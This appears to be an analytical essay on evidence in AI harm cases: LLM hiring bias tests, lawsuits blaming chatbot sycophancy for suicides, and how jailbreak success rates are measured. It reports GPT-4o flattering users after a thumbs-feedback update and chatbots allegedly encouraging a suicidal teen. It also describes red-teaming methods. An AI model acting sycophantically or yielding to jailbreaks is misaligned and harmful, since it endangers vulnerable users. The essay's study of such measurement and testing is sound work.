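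Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. This is a serious gap in an age discrimination claim, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages. Workday also points out that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. Comparing the two groups is sensible, but anecdotes from applicants don't give rejection rates. A better test would check whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at a single employer grew after it switched the feature on.

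The pymetrics results could help Workday too. Lin reasoned that plaintiffs can prove a single policy's overall effect even if some employers show no disparity. Workday answers that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. If its tools favour older applicants for some jobs and younger ones for others, the overall numbers may look balanced, and the plaintiffs may have to prove their case employer by employer.

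### The same application under another name

A human manager cannot judge the same application twice without remembering the first time, so researchers have sent employers fictitious applications with comparable qualifications and different names. In the largest such study, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. Applicants with distinctively white names heard back 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

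A tester can give a model the same application twice, changing only the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) did this with 14 language models and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. Each model played a hiring manager and decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

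If the model passed half of all applicants, none of the racial gaps would come close to violating the four-fifths rule. Even a three-point gap would give a ratio of about 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Paired tests can detect much smaller effects than the rule flags because the applications in each pair differ only in the name.

The averages also don't show how often the name changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Together, these figures imply that about 2,180 of those answers favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but in each of these pairs one applicant got an interview and an otherwise identical one did not.

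Race did not necessarily decide all 3,643 pairs, because a model this sensitive might also answer differently for an Emily and an Anne. A tester could check by running pairs in which both names suggest a white applicant and counting how often the answer changes. One changed answer is direct evidence that the name mattered in that application, but linking the change to race requires testing many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another audit in which only the name changes, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

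### What a changed name can miss

An expert could try this on Mobley's applications, if Workday has kept the models and settings that scored them. His name may matter less than his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and his graduation year, 1995. These are proxies, details from which a model can infer race or age when neither is stated. The expert could change 1995 to 2015, but the résumé would still list jobs from before 2015. Removing those jobs would make him look both younger and less experienced, and either difference might explain a change in his score.

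Applicants can also reveal their group in the way they write. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites research in which nine models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details. It also cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, which found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in different ways, and that the choice of cue could reverse the direction of the measured bias. A model that treats Black and white names alike may therefore still respond to a college or dialect that signals race.

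Changing an applicant's name would not have affected the pymetrics models' scores, because they were based only on how people played the games. All the models would therefore have passed a name test, including those used for the 82 positions with adverse impact. Finding the problem required comparing many applicants.

Randomness also makes a single changed answer very weak evidence of discrimination. Suppose a model passes an application 55% of the time under one name and 45% under another. Two runs under the same name would disagree about half the time. A tester would need nearly 200 runs under each name before a gap of this size reached the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

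Gao and colleagues avoided this by setting the temperature to zero, but that setting hides the size of the effect. A different name that lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% changes the most likely answer, while one that lowers it from 99% to 51% does not. If the company provides token probabilities, a tester can directly compare the probability of "yes" under each name.

### Should a pattern be enough?

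In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority. According to the order, this liability pushes employers to consider race in order to keep groups' selection rates close. In the example with 60 men and 40 women, the employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by passing eight more women, whatever their scores, but that would be disparate treatment of the men. Critics also object that groups can differ in experience or schooling for reasons unrelated to the employer, who then has to defend a fair test in court.

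The worry about overcorrection is reasonable. Gao and colleagues think later training may have pushed models past neutrality, though they did not test the cause. They consider a preference for Black names as unfair as one for white names. The company pymetrics tried to remove disparities from its models, but many positions still had them.

Defenders reply that a bad ratio only starts the inquiry. The claimant still has to link the disparity to a particular practice, and an employer can keep a test that predicts good work. They can also point to Mobley's case, where Lin found no sign that Workday meant to discriminate. If the law required intent, Mobley's federal claims would have ended in 2024, even if the software was rejecting older applicants for no good reason. This argument is particularly strong for software, because a model can pick up a bias from past hiring data without anyone intending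 it. The critics' concern about quotas justifies looking closely at how a company fixes a disparity, but it doesn't justify ignoring the disparity.

An executive order can't repeal Title VII, and private lawsuits can continue. Lin certified the age group about three weeks after Trump signed the order. Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on future policy unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the EEOC had backed Mobley, but later claimants may not have its help. Applicants see only their own rejections, so they would need a court to order the company to hand over data about other applicants' rejections.

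## Suicide lawsuits against chatbot makers and the claim of defective design

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies that word to models that seek human approval, especially by flattering people or agreeing with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

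Like bias in a hiring model, sycophancy is hard to see in one output. A woman whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant can't tell whether it would have called any plan brilliant. Families suing chatbot makers over suicides blame this tendency, among others, and want courts to treat it as a design defect.

### How the update passed its tests

Late in training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

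To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
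| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once users' thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the score, training favours flattery, even if nobody wants a flattering model.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Some expert testers who chatted with the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the new version because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

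OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up rates one answer, usually just after the user has read it. Suppose two sisters quarrel over their mother's house, and each describes the quarrel to ChatGPT. If it tells each of them that she is completely right, a tester who reads only one answer may find it kind and sensible. The fault appears only when somebody compares the two. Similarly, agreeing with a sad remark can be comforting once, but agreeing for the two-hundredth time in a long conversation is dangerous when the person is becoming steadily more hopeless.

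### What makes a design defective

Product liability law distinguishes a manufacturing defect from a design defect. A bottle that explodes because of a crack has a manufacturing defect, since it differs from the bottle its maker intended. If every bottle is too thin, the design is defective.

Every copy of a chatbot's model has the same weights, so the probability of a dangerous answer is part of its design. A rare dangerous answer still resembles a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, because the company didn't want it. If courts treated each answer as a separate product, a company could be strictly liable for any answer that broke its own rules, however rare such answers were and however hard it had tried to prevent them.

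American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and California allows both. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a foreseeable way. Jurors can sometimes apply this test to a single event. They can decide that a car shouldn't explode at a red light without knowing how often it happens, and a parent might judge a homework helper that discusses methods of suicide with a child the same way. However, California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test suits only cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design. It may not suit claims about very long conversations, because it is unclear what ordinary people expect a chatbot to do after two hundred hours.

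The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a reasonable alternative design. In simple form, a company should adopt the alternative if

B < (D₀ − D₁) × V

where B is the yearly cost of the change, D₀ and D₁ are the yearly deaths under the old and new designs, and V is the value placed on preventing one death.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year with people who express suicidal intent. It answers dangerously in 2% of them, and one in 1,000 of those answers leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, for a total of 20 deaths a year. An alternative design stops the ordinary conversation after repeated signs of danger and connects the user to a crisis line, which reduces dangerous answers to 0.5% and deaths to five. Staff and engineering cost $30 million, and mistakenly interrupting novelists, nurses and students costs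 another $10 million in lost usefulness. If V, the value of preventing one death, is $10 million, the change prevents $150 million of harm for $40 million, so the old design is defective.

But some users might stop confiding in anyone after the chatbot cut them off. If this led to 12 more deaths a year, the new design would have 17 deaths instead of 5, and the change would prevent only $30 million of harm. The old design would then pass the test, with the same rate of dangerous answers as before. So to apply the test, the court needs to know both the rate of bad answers and what happens to people after good and bad answers. There is much less evidence about what happens to people afterward.

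Courts usually consider the same factors without doing this arithmetic. States differ on what the claimant must prove. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

### *Garcia* and the line between design and expression

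Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users converse with fictional characters. He became attached to one of them and exchanged messages with it moments before he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). At this stage, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

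American courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. One court refused to apply product liability to a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the claimant blamed the app's design, rather than any idea it expressed, for distracting a driver. Conway followed this distinction and held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

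| Garcia's complaints about content | Garcia's complaints about design |
| --- | --- |
| Sexual conversations | No check on users' ages |
| Characters' remarks about suicide | No way to report problems |
| | No way to exclude indecent content |
| | Characters programmed with human mannerisms |

The missing age check is clearly a matter of design, because it would be missing whatever the characters wrote. The human mannerisms, such as a stutter to show nervousness and sounds like "Uhm", are harder to classify. They are words in an output, but the company chose to build characters that way, so they recur across conversations, which makes them look like design. A tendency to agree with users is hard to classify for the same reason, and it matters more to the later lawsuits.

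Conway also reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This can't be enough to separate design from expression, because every output of a model depends on how somebody designed it. By the same reasoning, any complaint about words would be a complaint about design. A better test is whether the alternative design would change the model's behaviour across a whole class of situations, or whether the claimant just objects to one sentence.

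Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. She thought the defendants had listed similarities to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She also held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, and that this was enough to establish a duty of care. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

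Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one might give claimants false hope, or that lawsuits might overwhelm and destroy the AI industry. *Garcia* didn't show which was more likely, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the distinction Conway had drawn. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nevertheless cites her ruling as confirmation that courts are extending the design-based approach from social media to chatbots.

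### *Raine* and the conversation logs

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in.

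The complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It cites GPT-4o's memory of personal details, its imitation of human empathy, its sycophancy, its habit of prolonging conversations and its constant availability. It also cites two changes to OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation", but still not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

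These changes give the family something close to an alternative design, because OpenAI had already used a stricter rule. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports another possible alternative from the original complaint, which alleged that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that blocking was feasible, but weaker evidence that it would have been safer. A request for song lyrics is easy to recognise and harmless to refuse, whereas flatly refusing to discuss self-harm might leave a frightened teenager with no one to talk to.

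Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so it played no part in his death. When OpenAI withdrew the update, users went back to an earlier version that the company described as more balanced. Adam had presumably been using that version, or one close to it, at the end of his life. His parents therefore have to show that the ordinary GPT-4o was already too sycophantic. OpenAI has admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, which helps them because it means the company had no such test results for the earlier versions either.

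The family's lawyers also counted mentions of suicide in Adam's logs and found more than 200 by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. These counts are strong evidence that OpenAI had the information it needed to notice the danger, but poor evidence that ChatGPT's answers were bad. The 1,275 mentions include good answers along with terrible ones, since an answer that refers someone to the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline also mentions suicide.

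According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the full logs show it didn't cause his death. But a hundred referrals don't make up for an answer that helped him plan. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times he needed a referral. If every referral was a reply to a flagged message, roughly a quarter of the flagged messages received one. Someone has to read the replies, classify them as referrals, neutral answers or encouragement, and see how the mix changed over the months.

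The complaint says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The lawyers connect this to the February instruction. The timing fits, but a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any instructions. Comparing many users before and after the instruction would be a better test, but only OpenAI has the data.

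In a filing quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and relies on terms that forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. This is probably the weakest part of its defence, because product liability law generally expects makers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had foreseen conversations about suicide, since it wrote instructions for them. Its argument about causation is much stronger.

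The two sides disagreed over the logs themselves. OpenAI filed transcripts under seal and reported in December that the Raines wanted to keep only a selected part of them secret (OpenAI, 2025). Selection matters to both sides because either a few dreadful answers or a count of the good ones can mislead a jury about a year of conversation.

### From twelve lawsuits to thirty-three

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other California cases. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The families who requested the grouping argued that one judge should handle the shared evidence because the cases concerned the same version of the same product. That makes sense for evidence about GPT-4o's design, but determining whether the design caused a particular death still requires separate evidence for each person.

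Some of the later suits concern harm to people who weren't using ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that the chatbot intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. The son's estate is also suing, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause its case while the state courts deal with the mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026). In another case, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the user planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This resembles its defence against the radio host Mark Walters, where it had no knowledge of the particular false answer. A design claim partly avoids this argument because it concerns what the company should have known about its model, not about one customer.

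By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December, Focal News counted 33 in the coordinated group, now before Judge Ethan Schulman (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

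One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Both words are harmless, and the count shows a preoccupation but not who encouraged it. The more serious allegations are that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether to kill himself. OpenAI changed its models many times in the year between Adam Raine's death and his, so proof that the GPT-4o of early 2025 was defective would not show that the model Mathias used was defective too.

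Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as a claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. To support that charge, a state can compare what the company told parents with how the model behaves across many conversations. The model's tendencies and the company's knowledge of them are the central evidence, and the cause of any one death matters less.

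### OpenAI's averages and a single death

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. On a test set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the latest version of GPT-5 responded as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that the newer version was more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

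OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, and ChatGPT probably does better in ordinary conversations, so multiplying 1.2 million by the 9% failure rate does not show that it fails 108,000 suicidal people a week. A failure may also be an answer that left out a helpline number, which is far less serious than helping someone plan a suicide.

The figure for long conversations can mislead in the other direction, depending on what is being counted. If 95% of long conversations contain no failure, one in 20 contains at least one. But if 95% of individual replies are good and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 replies has only a 0.6% chance of being free of bad ones. Even if 99% of replies were good, a user who sent 377 worrying messages, the number flagged in Adam's logs, would get nearly four bad replies on average. Real failures probably cluster, since a conversation that has gone wrong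 once is likely to go wrong again, so some users would get no bad replies and others would get many. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

Averages like these are good evidence about a design, but they can't establish why one person died. The rise from 77% to 91% shows that a better design was possible by October 2025, though not that it was possible in April.

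Suppose that among 100,000 teenagers with similar histories, 10 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 15 would with one. The chatbot is responsible for 5 of the 15 deaths, or a third, but nobody can tell from the figures which 5. A civil claimant has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, so on statistics alone all 15 families would lose, including the 5 with a just claim. If 25 died with a chatbot instead of 15, it would be responsible for 15 of the 25 deaths, or 60%. All 25 families could then win, although 10 of those deaths would have happened anyway.

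A fall in the total number of suicides would not clear the company either. If its chatbot prevented ten suicides and caused five, it would have saved lives overall, but five families would still have lost someone because of it.

To go beyond the averages, a court needs evidence about the person. The logs show what Adam wrote before and after particular answers, and his family and doctors can describe how he was at the time. Experts can also restore an old version of the model and see how it would have answered him under the stricter instructions, but they can't test what he would have done next. So a court may be able to establish quite precisely that a safer design would have given a better answer, but still have to guess whether that answer would have saved him.

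### The new European rules

The European Union has already settled the question OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco, whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, whether it runs on a customer's device or on the company's servers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including a software update, can make them count as new.

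A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectation test, but "entitled" means that a court considers what people may reasonably demand rather than what they actually expect. The court also considers foreseeable use, the needs of the group the product is for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A company that controls its product through updates remains responsible for defects that those updates introduce. This rule covers cases like the GPT-4o episode, in which an update made a product worse. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later.

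The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier through presumptions, which the company can rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
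| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The court can also require the company to compile documents from its existing records. A family could therefore ask for the results of tests on long conversations, or for how often a particular version gave dangerous replies, instead of relying on one person's logs.

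These rules help a claimant more with proving a defect than with proving causation in a suicide case. Burns are typical of a battery that overheats, but a court may hesitate to call suicide typical of sycophancy, because suicide usually has several causes and most people a chatbot flatters come to no harm. The last presumption in the table could apply instead, but the claimant still has to show that the causal link is likely.

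The directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, also contain a version of Conway's distinction. Under them, information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book. European judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the content of an e-book or the behaviour of the software that produced it.

### Tying liability to published tests

This leaves companies unsure how safe their products must be. One remedy is to agree on tests beforehand and give the results some legal weight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, supervised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, also from 2025, would similarly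 have given certified developers a defence against injury claims.

In suicide cases, such a scheme could require a company to publish how often each version of its model responds dangerously to people in crisis, in short and long conversations. Outside testers would repeat the measurements. The company would know its target before release, and families would not have to begin by fighting to get the data.

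The April 2025 update is a good reason not to make such protection complete. It did well on OpenAI's tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. If passing the agreed tests had given full immunity, it would have covered a fault that OpenAI's own expert testers had partly noticed. Companies would also have reason to train their models for the agreed tests and overlook everything else.

A more limited rule would avoid most of these problems. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence of a sound design, but not as conclusive proof, and they could treat good published results the same way. Results that outsiders can't reproduce could count against the company, as the breach of a mandatory safety rule does under the European directive. Publishing nothing should also count against it, because otherwise honest companies would give their opponents evidence that secretive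 companies could withhold.

### Would design liability restrict speech?

The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free speech group, urged Conway to let an appeals court review her ruling immediately, arguing that uncertainty about constitutional rights discourages people from speaking. According to FIRE, Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. If a novelist isn't liable when a reader imitates a suicide in a book, it isn't obvious why a company should be liable when its chatbot discusses suicide.

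The objection is weak against proposed designs such as age checks, limits on memory and a way to reach a human counsellor, because they leave adults free to read about anything. It is stronger against claims about sycophancy, because a jury would have to decide what the model should have said to a despairing person. A company that fears such verdicts might block every mention of suicide, including in history lessons and conversations with bereaved parents.

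American courts have faced a similar problem with printed works. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable under product liability law after readers of its mushroom guide picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. A chatbot is like a book when it explains what the Stoics thought about death, but the comparison is much less convincing when it answers one distressed boy for months, remembers what he told it and adapts to his mood. Courts could limit design liability to this second kind of use and ask how the model tends to behave towards users who show signs of crisis, without making any subject off limits to chatbots.

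### Would makers have to insure every user?

More than 700,000 people die by suicide every year. If a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT in a given week, and those users are otherwise typical, then about 70,000 of them will have used it shortly before their deaths, even if it has no effect on anyone. At $10 million per death, damages would total $700 billion a year. No company could pay that, and it would be wrong to ask one to, since most of those deaths would have nothing to do with the chatbot.

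Design liability doesn't require this, as long as courts insist on both a defect and a causal link. In the worked example, the safer design would have prevented 15 deaths a year. Compensation for those deaths would be $150 million, or about 19 cents per user for 800 million users. The company could avoid most of that by spending $40 million on the safer design.

It is hard to separate the deaths a better answer would have prevented from those it would not. Jurors who have read a dead child's last messages may not ask carefully whether a better answer would have saved him, and a company that expects this may settle weak claims along with strong ones. Requiring certainty would be just as bad, because hardly any family could meet that standard. Judges can reduce both errors by having jurors first decide whether the model was defective, based on test results and the behaviour of alternative designs,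 and only then hear the evidence about why this person died.

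## Jailbreak tests: how many tries count as a failure?

Someone in distress usually accepts a chatbot's first answer, but someone who wants help with a crime can keep asking after a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Companies and researchers try jailbreaks on models to find weaknesses before criminals do, and usually report an attack success rate. A typical test has four steps.

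1. Researchers collect a list of harmful requests, from a few dozen to several thousand.
2. They send each request to the model, either as written or altered by a jailbreak, once or many times.
3. A judge marks each answer. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another model.
4. The researchers report the share of requests on which the attack worked.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. If a model refuses a request 99 times and answers it once, 1% of the attempts worked, but many studies would count the request as a success for the attacker.

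The choice of requests can distort a jailbreak test's results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that earlier researchers had written to break AI companies' usage rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model had complied, and two clearly would not. The test counts a model as unsafe even for answering acceptable requests. Repeated requests also distort the results. In AdvBench, a popular list of 520 requests, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness can count 24 times.

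### Answers that comply but are useless

The simplest way to judge a jailbreak attempt is to search the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count the attack as a success if none appear. This method can count useless answers as successes, as Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

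Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with factual answers. A judge model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that doesn't refuse but earns only 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A keyword search would have counted it as a complete success.

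To check the scores, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword search overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The keyword search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the human raters.

One reason is that many jailbreaks make the model less competent. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same thing happened when they used the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions.

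This offers developers little reassurance now. Outside testers found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent.

The measured success rate still depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, with 50 requests each. One kind ranked first when judged by a keyword search, with a 96.0% success rate, and last when judged by a model following StrongREJECT's criteria, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers to this attack, and in 31 of them the model had only restated the request.

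Even a good judge makes mistakes, and they matter most when real failures are rare. If the judge recognises a share h of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then on average

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, and about five out of six recorded successes are actually harmless answers.

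A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different kinds of mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's own way of responding safely for a harmful answer.

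*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. The vote should remove many false alarms, but it can't recover harmful answers that the first check missed.

### Two models that both score 1%

Suppose Model A complies 1% of the time with each of 100 harmful requests, while Model B always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. With one try per request, both have an expected attack success rate of 1%. But testers can also repeat each request and count that request as a failure if any of the answers is harmful. The formula for the probability of at least one failure in repeated tries then gives these results:

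| Tries per request | Requests on which A has failed | Requests on which B has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

After 100 tries at each request, the two models have still given about the same number of harmful answers, roughly 100 out of 10,000 each. A's are spread over about 63 requests, while B's all respond to the same one.

Which model is worse depends on the kind of harm. If the answers are instructions for a weapon, the first copy does most of the damage and the next 99 add little, so A is much worse unless B's one request is the most dangerous on the list. If each answer is a threatening letter to a different person, the two models do about equal damage.

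The remedies also differ. B's developer can concentrate on one request, while A's developer has to change how the model responds to all of them or limit the number of tries. If the company suspends an account after ten harmful requests, a user who wants one particular answer from A has about a 10% chance of getting it, compared with 63% after 100 tries. The limit doesn't help with B, which complies with that one request on the first try.

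At least one real model behaves more like A. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests once each to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak, it complied with none. When they sent each request 100 times, the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. They used the default temperature setting in a popular program for running open models.

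But the judge's mistakes also add up. With 100 tries per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would report failures on about 63 of 100 requests for a perfectly safe model, the same result as Model A's. In the Llama 2 experiment, the keyword search reported failures on all 50 requests, and some of the answers were gibberish containing words from the request. Testers who allow many tries therefore need a much more accurate judge than those who allow one.

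A company can also make its model more like A without noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 models 49 times per request at various settings. The average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, so a test with one try per request would have shown little change. But as the temperature rose, many requests that had almost no chance of getting a harmful answer came to have a small one, and the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries increased.

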